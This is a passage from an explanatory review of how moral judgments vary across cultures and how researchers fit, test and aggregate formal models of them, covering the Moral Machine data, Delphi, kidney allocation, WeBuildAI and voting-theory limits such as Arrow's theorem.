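The calculi based on double effect and dyadic morality give the agent's intention a fixed role, and the ADC model puts it in the agent component. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people everywhere give intention a fixed role in moral judgment. The study presented short stories to 322 people in Los Angeles, the rural Ukrainian community of Storozhnitsa, and eight small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders and small farmers.

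In the stories, someone takes another person's bag, poisons a well, hits a person or breaks a food taboo. Some versions described the act as deliberate and others as an accident. Other versions didn't state the intention but gave the person a motive for or against the act. Barrett and colleagues grouped the versions into "high intent" and "low intent".

Across all ten societies, high intent multiplied the odds of a judgment one step harsher on a five-point scale by about 5. The figure was 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and only 1.5 for the food taboo. Intent had the largest effects in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and no significant overall effect on Yasawa Island in Fiji or among the Himba of Namibia. Each society had only about 32 participants, so testing the effect of intent on one story in one society means comparing roughly 16 answers with 16 others. A moderate effect could have gone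 undetected in samples that small, but the differences between societies are still too large to ignore.

Dyadic morality is particularly hard to fit to communities that condemn accidental and deliberate harm equally. Suppose people rate the victims' vulnerability and the harm of a poisoned well at 4 each, and the poisoner's intention at 4 if the poisoning was deliberate and 1 if it was accidental. With k and α set to 1, wrongness is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 for the deliberate poisoning and 1 × 4 × 4 = 16 for the accident. Reducing α narrows the gap, but the same exponent applies to vulnerability and harm, so those would also count for less. Setting α to 0 would make the two scores equal, but it would also make every act of the same kind equally wrong.

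Varshney could reply that such a community sees the accidental poisoner as acting intentionally. Barrett and colleagues asked participants how intentional each act was, so their data could test this. If the community doesn't see the poisoning as intentional, the formula needs a separate exponent for intention, with its own value in each community.

Another set of stories, about a man who hits someone, complicates the seemingly easier solution of setting the agent's weight in the ADC formula to zero on Yasawa. In virtually every society, including Yasawa, people judged the man much less harshly if he was defending himself or had to get past the other person to put out a fire. Mental illness or an honest mistake greatly reduced blame in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, but not at all on Yasawa. The man's sincere belief that hitting people was right did not reduce blame anywhere.

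If the agent component covers all of a person's reasons, its weight on Yasawa would have to be zero for mistakes but positive for self-defence. A designer could avoid this contradiction by treating self-defence as a different deed and the extinguished fire as a better consequence. So whether Yasawa differs from Los Angeles in weights or in structure depends partly on how the designer assigns these features to the components.

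### Intention matters in some situations more than others

In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) later argued against ranking cultures by how much they care about intentions. They pointed out that the societies in the ten-society data differed more in how they judged particular stories than in the overall effect of intention. The variation between stories was about twice as large.

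*The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015), for example, describes a belief in Madagascar that incest brings catastrophe, even if the couple don't know that they are related, and that innocent people suffer for it. The same people distinguish clearly between accident and intent when someone kills a neighbour's chicken. In research that Barrett and Saxe review, American adults without legal training also ignored intentions for speed limits and the age of consent. A single weight for intention is therefore wrong even within one culture.

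Barrett and Saxe think that intention matters in much the same situations everywhere. It counts more in cases of theft and injury, when the accused is a competent, high-status individual, and when people want to express indignation. It counts less for inherently dangerous acts, for taboos about sex and food, when a group is accused, and when the aim is to restore peace. If they are right, one calculus could serve many cultures, provided that it adjusted the weight on intention to the situation in the same way everywhere.

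Cultures could still classify the same situation differently. People who depend on scarce water may regard putting anything into a shared well as dangerous, and so see the accidental poisoner as reckless. A designer would then have to change the rating of the act, not the weight on intention. Such differences in classification could plausibly explain the harsh judgments in some societies, but Barrett and Saxe proposed this explanation after seeing the results. To test it, researchers would need to ask people how dangerous the act was and check whether their answers predicted how much they blamed the poisoner.

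The purpose of a judgment is harder to capture in a single score. American courts can order someone to compensate a victim without finding any bad intention, and reserve punitive damages for worse conduct. Village courts among the Enga of Papua New Guinea ignore intentions when they settle accidents and first offences, but send serious or repeat offenders to the formal courts. For such cases, a calculus would need at least two outputs, one for what the person owes and one for how much blame they deserve.

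Collective guilt is another structural problem. Barrett and Saxe cite a study by Curtin and colleagues, who searched historical ethnographies and found evidence of it in 45 of the 71 societies with enough information. A whole family may be held responsible for a killing that most of its members knew nothing about. The dyadic formula divides intention among those who act together, so relatives who did nothing get no share. Large societies also assign collective responsibility. American law, for example, holds companies liable for harm that no employee intended or foresaw.

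The formulas also omit some shared influences on judgment. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* examined five small-scale and two large-scale societies. Its results suggest that people condemn a wrong less severely if it happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority approved of it. Neither the ADC formula nor the dyadic one has a term for any of these factors. A designer might prefer to leave them out, because an AI system that judged distant wrongs more leniently would match people's judgments but be less impartial.

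### What every society seems to value

If people everywhere value the same things, a calculus could use the same list of features across cultures, even where the weights differ. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) propose such a list. Their theory, morality as cooperation, holds that moral rules solve recurring problems of cooperation. *Trust and Cooperation* summarizes the seven kinds of morality the theory predicts: family values, group loyalty, reciprocity, bravery, respect, fairness and property rights.

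Curry and colleagues checked these predictions against anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies. *Trust and Cooperation* reports that the descriptions almost always mentioned the predicted behaviours and uniformly presented them as good. This supports giving each of the seven features a positive weight, but it doesn't show how large each weight should be. For example, two societies may both value family and fairness but disagree about whether a manager should hire a cousin or a better-qualified stranger.

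The uniformity may also partly reflect what anthropologists wrote down. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religion and cooperation, warns that databases of coded ethnographies have systematic gaps, unrepresentative samples of cultures and outdated coding. A record that a society praises bravery doesn't show how many of its members disagree, so sixty records that agree are much weaker evidence than sixty surveys would be.

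The list also does not obviously cover food taboos or the Malagasy horror of incest. A defender could reply that the incest taboo is cooperative because people believe it protects everyone's crops and children. But if any rule that people believe benefits the public counts as cooperation, it is hard to imagine a moral rule that would refute the theory.

Moral foundations theory includes such rules directly. *Separate and unequal* lists its six current foundations as care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Proportionality means giving people what their actions and contributions deserve. Earlier versions had a single fairness foundation, which Atari and colleagues split into equality and proportionality in a 2023 revision based on cross-cultural research.

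The distinction between equality and proportionality matters for a moral calculus. Suppose two workers share a $400 bonus after one has packed 30 boxes and the other 10. An equal split gives them $200 each, while a proportional split gives them $300 and $100. One community may consider the equal split fair and another the proportional one, even if both care strongly about fairness. If the calculus has a single fairness term that rates the equal split higher, giving that term more weight would move the verdict further from the second community's judgment.

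## Models of moral judgment fitted to human data

Surveys can show that two communities both value fairness, but a calculus also needs a weight, a number for how much fairness counts. Researchers usually estimate these weights by fitting a formula to people's choices. They assume that each option has a hidden score and that people usually choose the option with the higher score. They then search for the weights that make the observed choices most likely.

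### From choices to weights

Several studies ask which of two patients should receive a kidney when only one is available. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, use a standard formula for such choices:

ln [P(A) / P(B)] = Σ β_F (A_F − B_F)

P(A) is the probability that a person chooses patient A. A_F and B_F are the patients' values on a feature F, such as the number of children they support, and β_F is the weight of that feature. The right-hand side, d, is A's score minus B's, and the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + e^−d). Equal scores give each patient a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and 3 gives A a 95% chance.

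In this invented example, a hundred people answer each of three questions, and the formula gives one weight to each decade of life gained and another to each child.

| Comparison | People choosing A | Prediction with weights 1.0 and 0.5 | Prediction with weights 0.81 and 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gains one decade more | 73 | 73 | 69 |
| A has one child more | 62 | 62 | 66 |
| A gains one decade more, B has one child more | 50 | 62 | 54 |

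The first pair of weights fits two comparisons perfectly but misses the third by 12 points. The second pair misses all three by 4 points, but it makes the 300 answers together about eight times as probable, and no other pair makes them more probable. The fitted formula can also predict judgments in cases that nobody has judged. If A would gain two more decades than B, and B has one more child than A, the difference is 2 × 0.81 − 0.66 = 0.96, so the formula predicts that about 72% of people would choose A.

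The 4-point misses could be due to chance, because the margin of error with a hundred answers is about ten points. With 10,000 answers to each question, misses of that size would show that a plain sum leaves something out.

Researchers can also ask people directly how much each feature matters, as Gros and colleagues did for driving. When Keswani and colleagues had some participants score and rank the features, the participants' answers differed from the weights learned from their choices. A designer who uses only one of these methods may therefore miss part of what people value.

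### Weights for each person and each group

The example above fits one set of weights to everyone, so it hides individual differences, as the Moral Machine's published averages do. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) instead estimates separate weights for each Moral Machine user.

Their model first breaks the characters down into more abstract features, so that a female doctor counts as "female" and "doctor". It then assumes that the weights of people in the same group vary around a shared norm:

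w_i ~ Normal(w^g, Σ^g)

Here w_i is person i's weights and w^g is the group's average weights. Σ^g describes how much members' weights differ on each feature and which weights tend to go together. For example, people who give a high weight to infants probably also give a high weight to pregnant women, so a person's decision about one is evidence of how they weigh the other.

The group norm is useful because one session's 13 dilemmas are too few to estimate about 18 weights reliably. Suppose the group's average weight for youth is 1.0, with a variance of 0.25 between people. The estimate from one user's few decisions alone is 3.0, with an error variance of 0.75. In the best combined estimate, the user's own answers count for 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75), or a quarter, so the weight is 1.0 + 0.25 × (3.0 − 1.0) = 1.5. As the user answers more questions, the error variance shrinks and the combined estimate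 moves towards 3.0.

Kim and colleagues trained the model on the first eight decisions of up to 128 users and predicted each user's other five. Its accuracy improved as they added users. A version that gave people individual weights but no group norm did not improve, because it did not use one person's decisions to predict another's. The paper also reports that the model outperformed versions with a single set of weights for everyone. In a separate sample of 1,727 American users, people took longer over the dilemmas that were hard for the model to predict. This supports the idea of a hidden score, since a choice between two options with similar scores should be difficult.

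A group in this model can be a country. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with 99 Danish users, estimating a national norm and how each user departed from it. But they did not compare countries, and their accuracy test treated all the sampled users as one group, so it does not show whether knowing someone's country improves predictions. If Danes differ from one another much more than the average Dane differs from the average Japanese person, estimating a separate norm for each country would do little to improve predictions.

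The model is a statistical version of the weaker cross-cultural claim, in which everyone shares a structure and only the weights vary. It assumes this shared structure without testing it. An exception that only one country makes, such as excusing children who cross on a red light, would just distort that country's weights for children and red lights. The bell-shaped distribution can also mislead, because in a country with two opposed camps of equal size, the estimated norm would lie between them and might describe hardly anyone.

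### What a simple formula misses

*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) measures how much a simple formula leaves out, using about 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The basic formula, which has 22 adjustable numbers, adds up a value for each character in a group, then subtracts penalties if saving the group requires the car to swerve or if its members are crossing illegally.

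They compared this formula with a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples without a fixed formula. The network had over 3,000 adjustable numbers and did worse than the formula on small samples but better on large ones. The researchers then added terms to the formula in four rounds. All the results below except the last are for dilemmas that were not used to fit the models.

| Model | Decisions predicted correctly |
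|---|---|
| Penalties only | 63.0% |
| Character values only | 71.9% |
| Basic formula with both | 75.6% |
| Plus six contrasts, such as young against old | 76.0% |
| Plus further contrasts | 76.4% |
| Plus combinations of two factors | 76.4% |
| Plus combinations of three factors | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Majority answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The basic formula was only 1.2 percentage points behind the network, and the added terms closed that gap. The last row gives a rough upper limit on accuracy, because people disagree about the same dilemma and a model that gives one answer per dilemma can do no better than predict the majority each time. The 80.4% figure is somewhat too high as a target because it is measured on the same answers used to determine the majorities. So even the basic formula came within five points of the best possible result. This is strong evidence that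 an explicit calculus can reproduce the verdicts of one large population, at least when someone supplies the relevant features.

A gap of 1.2 points can still hide serious errors. In one dilemma, the car had to either stay on course and kill a person who was crossing illegally or swerve and kill an animal that was crossing legally. About 30% of 2,541 people chose to kill the person, but the formula predicted about 70% because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues corrected this with a rule that favours humans in any choice between humans and animals.

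They found such errors by comparing the formula with the network instead of with the raw data, because in a very large dataset the biggest differences between a formula and the data are often flukes. For example, 99.4% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats, but only 11 to 26% made that choice in 44 similar dilemmas. The network had learned the general pattern and predicted 17% for the odd case, so this comparison kept the researchers from changing a formula that was probably right.

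The later rounds produced less obvious terms. The rule favouring humans over animals worked badly for criminals, so the model needed an exception for them. In another interaction effect, people penalized illegal crossing less when a group consisted only of children than when an adult was with them. Agrawal and colleagues tested three such findings in new experiments with 2,086 people, which mostly confirmed them. When the alternative was a dog, participants saved criminals 11 to 28% less often than other humans.

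A designer might want to leave the exception for criminals out of a car's decisions. With an explicit formula, the designer can just delete it, whereas a neural network spreads the same pattern over thousands of numbers. The two were equally accurate here, so the formula's transparency did not reduce its accuracy.

Because the data pool answers from all over the world, the formula's accuracy in any one country is unknown. The six contrasts that Agrawal and colleagues added in the first round were also the ones the Moral Machine's designers used to construct the dilemmas. Some of the added terms may therefore describe how people respond to this game, where two groups often differ in one conspicuous way, and would be less useful on a real road.

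### Learning a group's values from a cooking game

Choices about crashes are hypothetical. Researchers can also use inverse reinforcement learning to study what people do when helping someone means giving something up. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives rewards and learns how to earn them. The inverse method infers from observed behaviour the rewards that would explain it.

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, applied it to 190 White and 110 Latino residents of the United States. They played a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two chefs in adjoining kitchens have a minute to make as many onion soups as possible. One chef has onions close to the stove, and the other has to walk much further for them. The better-placed chef can pass an onion across a small bridge but loses cooking time by doing so. Participants started in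 the better position and did not know that the other chef, who called for help, was a computer program.

In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The difference was statistically significant but less than half a standard deviation, so the groups overlapped heavily. In the second round, participants played the disadvantaged chef, and half of them received help. Those who had received help shared significantly more in the third round than in the first, while the others shared about as much as before. The difference between the ethnic groups was no longer statistically significant in the third round. One minute of help therefore changed the behaviour from which the method was supposed to learn a group's values.

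The researchers trained one AI agent on each group's games. Both agents had high inferred rewards for having onions in their own pot. The agent trained on Latino players valued an onion on the bridge or in the other chef's hands more than the other agent did. It also valued sharing more, relative to cooking, in six new kitchen layouts without further training.

A harder test replaced onions with money. At each step, the agent could keep its savings or donate one unit to a poorer agent, while both faced unpredictable expenses. The agent trained on Latino players again donated more often. But the researchers connected the two situations by hand, relabelling "other agent has onion" as "other agent has the resource". The agents did not make this connection themselves, although deciding which features of a new situation correspond to those of an old one is a large part of moral judgment.

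On the new tasks, the study also compared the agents with each other, not with people. The results show that an agent keeps its relative generosity when the task changes, but not that Latino or White Americans would donate at the agents' rates. The study covered only two groups in one country and one kind of moral behaviour. In a University of Washington news release (2025), Rajesh Rao, one of the researchers, suggested that companies could use the approach to adapt a model to a culture before deploying it there. According to the release, the approach needs testing with more cultural groups, competing values and more complicated problems.

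Unlike surveys, learning from behaviour also has the problem that people often fail to do what they think is right. A player who keeps every onion may believe that sharing would be better but want a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning would then produce a low estimate of how much the player values helping. An AI system trained this way could therefore match a community's behaviour and still conflict with its moral intuitions.

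### Delphi and its critics

The models above work from lists of features that researchers have chosen. Delphi, a system from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, instead takes a short description in ordinary English. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained its language model on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations from raters who were mostly educated white Americans (*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*).

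Delphi's answers can change appropriately with small changes in wording. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. In a test on 1,000 new situations, human raters accepted 92.8% of its answers. GPT-4, then a leading model, scored 79.5% without examples.

This does not make Delphi better at moral prediction than the Moral Machine formula, which scored 76.8%. The raters assessed whether Delphi's answers were plausible, which is an easier standard than predicting what one person will choose. The Moral Machine's dilemmas are also designed to divide people, while Delphi's training data include a set of situations chosen because they are unambiguous. Delphi does show that a system can often match the judgments of one population without an explicit moral formula.

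Delphi was less successful outside that population. It correctly treated kissing on the cheek as a normal greeting in France and a rude one in Vietnam, but it judged eating with the left hand normal in India and Sri Lanka, where many people find it offensive. When Jiang and colleagues tested it on statements that 213 groups of people have various human rights, it failed to affirm 1.3% of the statements. The failures were most common for poor and homeless people and for people from some regions with current conflicts.

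A hybrid version of Delphi adds rules based on ten moral principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain". It breaks a situation into parts, rewords it, and collects Delphi's verdicts on all the versions. It then looks for the most coherent set of verdicts, gaining points for each verdict it keeps and one point for each contradiction it removes. The majority of the remaining verdicts decides the answer.

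Delphi's verdict on the whole situation is worth three points, and each rule's verdict is worth one. The program keeps Delphi's verdict if it contradicts two rules, because discarding it would lose three points and gain two, but discards it if it contradicts four, for a net gain of one point. The program can also discard or override a rule against killing, so the principles are not absolute prohibitions.

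The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate on difficult, morally charged questions that users had put to Delphi, such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs, but 2.0% less accurate on the ordinary test situations. The explicit rules helped most with unusual cases, and they let a designer see which verdicts had produced an answer. But someone still had to choose the rules. Jiang and colleagues say that using Gert's principles is not an endorsement and that other rules could replace them. Rules from a different culture would be an obvious choice, but the study did not test any.

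Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that better accuracy would not solve Delphi's main problems. Delphi's developers present it as a description of people's judgments, but a user who asks whether an act is wrong and is told "it's wrong" has received a moral instruction. Talat and colleagues also object to averaging moral opinions. The average of many guesses about an ox's weight can be close to its true weight, but moral opinions have no such standard, and their average can reproduce a majority's prejudice, such as hostility to Roma people in parts of Europe.

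They also argue that moral views improve through debate, but a model gives people nobody to argue with or hold responsible. The data mix moral, medical and religious judgments. For example, Delphi answered "you shouldn't" both to drinking coffee when pregnant and to drinking it as a Mormon.

The public soon found other odd answers. According to an essay for the Carnegie Council, Delphi labeled spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children acceptable, but spending $15 billion wasteful. Within days of the launch, a disclaimer appeared on the website.

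Jiang and colleagues reply that their data represent the judgments of particular people, that they do not necessarily endorse those judgments, and that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. They defend learning from many people's examples because it leaves less room for the researchers' own values, but they accept that explicit principles should then correct shared biases. They also cite research that finds substantial similarities between different societies' moral systems. An earlier version of the work, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), argues that AI systems already make morally important decisions, such as screening job applications, so leaving them without any moral sense is not a neutral choice.

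Talat and colleagues reply to that last argument that a seat belt makes a car safer without understanding ethics, and that engineers can likewise build specific safeguards into AI systems. This works for known dangers, but a general-purpose assistant also needs some way to respond to questions its designers did not anticipate. The objection to averaging is stronger, and it applies equally to a formula with weights fitted to survey data. But an explicit formula at least lets critics identify the weight they want to change, which they could not do with the original Delphi.

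### People who change their answers

All these models treat a person's answers as evidence of stable values. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* with two studies of 30 and 82 participants. Participants chose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The studies repeated six comparisons across sessions, changing the order of the patients and their features.

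In the second study, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on comparisons that nearly everyone agreed about, but only 86 to 88% of the time on controversial ones. Few of the changes seem to have been accidental clicks, since participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it in fewer than 2% of cases. Boerstler and colleagues also cite research by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8 to 20% of participants reversed their judgments about sacrificing some people to save others.

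Keswani and colleagues repeated the kidney study with more people and more features. The 404 participants in their analysis completed at least three sessions and changed their answers to repeated questions 6 to 20% of the time on average. They were less consistent when a comparison involved more trade-offs.

People's inconsistency limits how accurate any model of their judgments can be. If a person gives their usual answer to a hard question 86% of the time, even a perfect model of that person will be wrong in 14% of cases. The person's own earlier answer is a worse guide, because two answers from different days will agree about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). A model that predicts 80% of someone's answers to such questions may therefore do better than assuming they will repeat an earlier answer.

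Even in a large group, inconsistent answers make a majority look smaller than it is, which shrinks the fitted weights. Suppose 70% of a population usually prefer patient A, and everyone gives the opposite of their usual answer 14% of the time. About 64% of survey answers would then favour A (0.70 × 0.86 + 0.30 × 0.14). This particularly affects comparisons between cultures. If participants in one country are more tired or less familiar with online surveys, their weights will be smaller even if they hold the same values as participants elsewhere. Comparing ratios between weights is safer because uniform carelessness changes them much less. Repeating some questions in every country would let researchers estimate the inconsistency and correct for it.

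Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and found that the models' predictions agreed less the further apart the sessions were. For people whose answers and models were both unstable, the error in predicting their choices was 5 to 16% higher than for stable participants, and it grew over time. Weights from a single survey may therefore go out of date, although two weeks is too short to show how fast.

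Some participants seemed to use fewer features in later sessions, while others changed in ways that looked random, and not all of these changes are errors. One person may stop considering a patient's criminal record after deciding on reflection that it should not matter, while another may ignore it out of boredom with the survey. Their choices could look identical, so a designer who has only the choices cannot tell whether to use the earlier weights, the later ones or an average of the two. The designer would also need participants to explain why they changed their minds.

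## Combining the judgments of groups that disagree

Even if researchers could measure every group's weights perfectly, a system that serves several groups would still have to make one decision. Suppose a car has three possible manoeuvres, with these ratings:

| Manoeuvre | Agent | Deed | Consequence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Y | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Z | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

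Three groups of equal size each care about only one component. The agent group ranks the manoeuvres X, Y, Z, the deed group ranks them Y, Z, X, and the consequence group ranks them Z, X, Y.

If the groups vote on two manoeuvres at a time, X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each time by two groups to one. So whatever the car does, two of the three groups would have preferred the same other manoeuvre. Voting in rounds would only hide this problem, because the winner depends on the order of the votes. If X faces Y first and the winner then faces Z, Z wins, but if Y faces Z first and the winner then faces X, X wins.

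Averaging the groups' weights gives each component a third of the total, and the manoeuvres tie at 3. A small change in the ratings can break the tie without removing the circle. If X's consequence rating rises to 4, X wins with an average of 3.33, although the deed and consequence groups still prefer Z. This happens because X beats Z by 4 points for the agent group, while Z beats X by only 2 points for the deed group and 1 point for the consequence group. That is a good reason to choose X only if a point means the same to every group.

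### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting method avoids all such problems. The theorem covers methods that accept any set of individual rankings of three or more options and turn them into one collective ranking without circles. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, list the three conditions that no method of this kind can satisfy together:

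- **Pareto principle:** if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single person's ranking always prevails.

A designer could give up non-dictatorship by always following the manufacturer's ranking, but the other groups' data would then have no effect. Giving up the Pareto principle is even harder to defend, because the car might choose one manoeuvre when every group preferred another.

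Many voting methods give up independence instead. The Borda count, for example, gives an option one point for each option ranked below it on each ballot. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) shows how this can change the winner. Half of the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w, and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. Taking one voter from each half, x wins with 4 + 2 = 6 points, against 1 + 4 = 5 for y. If u and v are removed, the rankings become x, y, w and y, w, x, and y wins by 3 points to 2. No voter has changed how they rank x against y, and neither u nor v was going to win. The part of a car's software that lists the possible manoeuvres could therefore affect which one wins, even by adding manoeuvres that nobody would choose.

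A designer can also limit the method to questions on which people's preferences have a simple pattern. Suppose the groups disagree only about how much room a car should leave when it passes a cyclist, and each prefers distances closer to its own ideal. Majority voting then produces no circle, because the middle group's ideal beats every other distance. But this restriction rarely helps when the groups must choose several weights at once.

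Averaging scores also avoids Arrow's theorem, which applies to rankings, but it requires comparing the strength of different groups' preferences. Careless answers shrink fitted weights, so a country with careless participants would have less influence on an average of raw weights. Rescaling every country's weights to the same total would fix this, but it would also erase any real differences between countries in how strongly people feel.

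Some decisions may not need a collective answer. Baum and Slavkovik discuss the economist Amartya Sen's liberalism condition, which leaves certain matters to individuals. Someone who considers nudity wrong, for example, may want their own phone to block nude images whatever other users think. Countries could similarly choose their own settings for cars, though each would still have to combine its residents' views. However, Sen proved that the liberalism condition can conflict with the Pareto principle.

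### A vote among models of 1.3 million people

Noothigattu and colleagues built a decision system from the Moral Machine data. They used 18,254,285 choices to estimate a separate set of weights for each of 1,303,778 users, then averaged these into a single set. When a car faces a dilemma, the system scores each option with the average weights and chooses the one with the highest score. The researchers intend the system as a last resort, for cases that the car cannot avoid and the law does not settle.

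They also proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters in their system. Any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalizes an option for gaining support, would count the option with the highest average score as a winner.

The result applies to votes simulated from the averaged model, not to the original users' rankings, so it does not escape Arrow's theorem. A model that gives each option one average score cannot produce a circle. In the example of the three manoeuvres, averaging the weights would have turned the circle into a three-way tie before any vote took place, which makes the averaging the important decision.

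To test how much this averaging changes the outcome, the researchers compared the averaged model's choice in 3,000 dilemmas with the winner of a Borda count based on the individual models. The two agreed 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten. These figures do not measure agreement with people, because both methods rely on the same individual models and would share their mistakes.

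Those models may be poor because each user made only about 14 choices. A simulation with 20 artificial voters found the group's true winner 84.3% of the time with 30 choices per voter, and 92.4% of the time with 100. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that Kim and colleagues' method, which uses a group's answers to improve the estimates for each member, could reduce the problem.

The average also gives every user one vote, so a country's influence depends on how many of its residents visited the website. Giving each country one vote would avoid this, but a person in a small country would then have far more influence than a person in a large one.

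### Food donations

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a system designed by the people it affects. The researchers worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers drive donated food to organizations such as food pantries. Someone has to decide which organization gets each donation. Sending it to the nearest one saves volunteers time but may leave poorer or more distant places with less.

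Donors, volunteers, recipient organizations and the nonprofit's staff took part. Each participant built a model of how they thought donations should be distributed. For each new donation, the models rank the possible recipients and a Borda count combines the rankings. The program then gives the staff its recommendations, with explanations, and the staff make the decision.

Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs and considered the combined system fair. In a test on past donations, it distributed food more equitably than human dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in the managers' decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues, some of whom worked on both projects, report that many participants answered up to 100 comparisons, and that their models predicted such answers with roughly 90% accuracy.

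These results are encouraging for communities with a shared purpose. They are weaker evidence about groups from different cultures, because all the participants were involved with one charity and presumably wanted it to succeed. Lee and colleagues also warn that the model-building method may have influenced the beliefs participants expressed.

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), which draws on 80 papers about participatory AI and interviews with 12 of their authors, found that most projects consulted people about particular settings instead of letting them make the main design decisions. By that standard, asking the public only for the weights of a calculus would be limited participation, because the designers would already have chosen its structure.

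### Kidney transplants

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, also let the public choose some of the features. In a kidney exchange, patients trade willing donors who are incompatible with them. An algorithm looks for the combination of trades that allows the most transplants, and several combinations often tie. The researchers used public judgments to break these ties.

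They first asked 100 online workers to name four patient characteristics that should affect priority and four that should not. Age received 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, though the instructions had given it as an example. Health-related behaviour received 53 and 5, and general health 44 and 9. The researchers kept these three characteristics and dropped less popular ones, such as having dependents (18 and 5).

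A new group of 289 people then chose between imaginary patients who were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and were either otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. This gave eight types of patient and 28 possible pairs. Participants chose the young, healthy, light drinker in 94.0% of that patient's comparisons, and the old, heavy drinker with a history of cancer in 6.4%.

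The researchers converted these choices into a score for each type of patient, and also fitted a simpler formula that gave each characteristic a fixed effect. The published table seems to list the simpler formula's scores against the wrong patients, because the effects don't combine as the formula requires. If the scores are reordered to fit the formula, both methods rank all eight types identically. In this case, a formula without interactions between characteristics was therefore enough to reproduce the public's ranking.

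In simulations of five years of matching, the standard algorithm and the adapted one each found a match for about 61.7% of patients. But the adapted algorithm matched the highest-ranked type of patient nearly twice as often as the lowest. The change in algorithm mainly affected pairs whose blood types made them hard to match, such as those with a type O patient.

Freedman and colleagues then replaced the scores, which ranged from 1 to 0.003, with nearly equal ones in the same order, and this made little difference. Two communities that agreed on the ranking could therefore share the system even if they disagreed about the size of the scores. The result depends on using the scores only to break ties. An algorithm that could sacrifice two low-ranked patients to save one high-ranked patient would be much more sensitive to the size of the scores.

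Using the scores in that way would also be hard to justify. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that people who choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time do not necessarily value the young patient nine times as much. Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their weights in a real exchange. They would want input from patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff, and the online workers may not represent the public.

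### How averaging treats a minority

The average in Noothigattu and colleagues' system gives a minority less than its proportional share of influence. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), Feffer, Heidari and Lipton prove this for a population of two groups, each with uniform preferences.

They represent a group's weights as an arrow of fixed length. Suppose 70% of people care only about passengers' safety and 30% care only about pedestrians' safety. The two arrows are at right angles. If the options vary evenly in all directions, the groups disagree about half of all pairs of options. The average arrow has a weight of 0.7 for passengers and 0.3 for pedestrians, which puts it 23 degrees from the majority's arrow. The minority's share of the disputes is:

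(angle from average to majority) / (angle from minority to majority) = 23 / 90 ≈ 26%

The minority does worse as the disagreement grows. This table applies the formula to a minority of 30%:

| Angle between the groups | Pairs on which they disagree | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

These figures assume that everyone reports their weights honestly. In the example with the right angle, the majority could falsely report a weight of 0.90 for passengers' safety and −0.43 for pedestrians' safety, as if it wanted pedestrians to be in danger. If the minority reports its true weights, the average is 0.63 for passengers and zero for pedestrians. The car ignores pedestrians' safety, exactly as the majority wanted, and the minority cannot improve the result by changing its report.

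Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome, meaning one in which neither group can gain by changing its report. If the groups are similar in size and want nearly opposite things, there may be no stable outcome, and each group always has a reason to change its report again.

Visitors to a website are unlikely to work out such a strategy, especially if they don't know that anyone will use their answers. A car manufacturers' association could do so more easily if it knew its reports would set the weights. The result for honest groups is more worrying in practice because it requires no strategy.

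Taking the median of each weight instead of the average prevents any individual from gaining by lying. But if 70% of people belong to a group whose members all give the same weight, the median is always that group's weight, so the minority has no influence on the result even when everyone is honest.

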